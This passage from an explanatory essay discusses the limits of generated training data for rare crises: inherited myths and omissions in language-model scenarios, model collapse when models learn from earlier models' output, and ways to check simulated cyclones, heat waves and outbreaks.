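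Even a large improvement would need careful interpretation, because NeuralGCM learned its corrections from weather records that include strong cyclones, and the altered storms could contain some of that information. In that case, the test would show that one model's output can help train another on strong cyclones, but not that a developer can create useful examples of an event that no model has been trained on.

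### Inherited myths and omissions

A language model trained on stories of panic and looting may put both into the emergencies it writes. In the subway fire that Hu and colleagues describe, the system wrote seven versions of events, and the most dangerous ended in a stampede during the evacuation. Crowds do sometimes crush people, but if a training set used stampedes to make its worst cases dramatic, an agent could learn that evacuating people is riskier than it is.

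Checking facts against manuals would not necessarily solve this. A manual will show that fire trucks cannot reach an underground platform, but it may repeat the same myth about crowds. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a check for false statements does not detect missing information.

The best reply is that a designer could draw the main facts from another source and ask the language model only to write the messages and logs. In the earlier health office example, the designer could specify 18 harmless cases of sick nurses for every two outbreaks. A model asked simply to write about outbreaks would probably leave out the false alarms. The designer would need access to the office's files to do this, so the method makes better use of private records but still requires them.

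### When models learn from other models' output

A second objection is that rare cases may disappear if each generation of models learns from text the previous one produced. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They explain that rare events disappear first, because a limited sample may not include them.

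If an event has probability *q*, the chance that a sample of *M* cases contains no example of it is

(1 − q)^M.

An event with a probability of one in 1,000 has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 cases. A model that learns only from a sample without the event will never produce it, so the loss is permanent. In a series of five samples of this size, each drawn from a model that has perfectly learned the previous sample, the event has about a 73 percent chance of disappearing by the fifth.

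Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on a small language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points from an initial 34. When they mixed in a random 10 percent of the original text each time, the models became only slightly worse.

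Later work supports this remedy. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that models do not collapse when developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and models collapse extremely fast. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, keeping real human data in the training mix is now the standard protection against collapse, and relying on only a few sources of generated text makes a model more fragile.

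Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. They argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume developers throw away their old data after each round of training. But they consider the threat to rare cases real, and distinguish a model's average error from its error on rare cases alone.

That distinction matters a great deal for crises. Suppose 2 percent of a corpus is about crises, the middle estimate above, and a model's error is initially the same on that text as on the rest. If its error on crisis text doubled, its average error would rise by only 2 percent, which a developer could easily overlook.

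Counting rare cases is not enough to detect the loss either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained small image generators on pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. This can happen when random changes to generated images make other items look just enough like bags to be counted and make the real bags less typical.

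Similarly, a collection of generated epidemics might keep the same number of stories labeled "epidemic" while gradually losing the details that make outbreaks difficult, such as conflicting reports and delayed test results. This is only a possibility, because Zhang and colleagues did not study language models. A developer could check for it by counting those details as well as the labels.

One round of generation can also favor ordinary cases. Gu and colleagues explain that image and data generators tend to produce typical examples, and they describe several ways to correct this. One method fits a separate curve to the extremes and generates cases from that part of the distribution. Another gives the generator random inputs drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution.

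The real record of wars and epidemics is small enough to include in every round of training, so developers have little excuse for losing it. But keeping real data protects only the cases it contains. If models gradually stop producing a gray swan, a plausible event missing from the record, there is no real data from which to restore it.

### Checking a case that has never happened

Researchers can partly test a generator by leaving a real event out of its training data and seeing whether it produces something similar. StormGen's developers did this with Hurricane Harvey. The test is much harder to run on a language model, because its training data probably already include any famous disaster. Passing the test also gives only indirect evidence that a generated event unlike any on record is realistic.

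Physical models provide another check. Hakim and Agrawal ran two more detailed versions of NeuralGCM from the altered starting conditions, and these produced storms with central pressures of 927 and 929 hectopascals in almost the same place. The agreement among the three versions is encouraging because their corrections were trained separately. But they share a basic design, and Hakim and Agrawal recommend tests with traditional high-resolution models.

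A check can also confirm the sampling without confirming the simulator. Lancelin and colleagues compared their 400 summers with 50,000 ordinary runs of PlaSim and found that they had correctly estimated how often PlaSim produces extreme heat. They point out that this does not show whether PlaSim's extremes match those of the real climate.

When developers can't check generated cases against physical laws, they often ask experts to judge them. Twenty specialists rated the emergencies generated by Hu and colleagues an average of 4.4 out of 5 for variety, accuracy, logic and practicality. These ratings are useful evidence that the cases contain few obvious mistakes. But the experts also learned from past events, so they might find an unprecedented crisis implausible.

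Experienced hospital managers could apply their knowledge better in an exercise than by rating a scenario. They could work through a generated outbreak in real time, with a supervisor who does not answer and a supplier played by someone from the industry. If several managers asked for a fact the scenario lacked, such as the expiry date of the masks in storage, the designer would learn of an omission. The people playing the supplier and the other hospitals might also react in ways that a language model had not suggested. However, everyone would know the shortage was not real, so the exercise would be weaker evidence about how frightened people behave.

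Economic simulators have the same weakness, but a designer can at least vary the assumption about how people react to a shortage. Other hospitals might order their usual number of masks in one version of the outbreak, twice as many in another, and ten times as many in a third. If the same order is best for the agent in all three, the designer does not need to know which version is right. If the best order changes, the agent needs to practice finding out what the other hospitals are doing before it buys.
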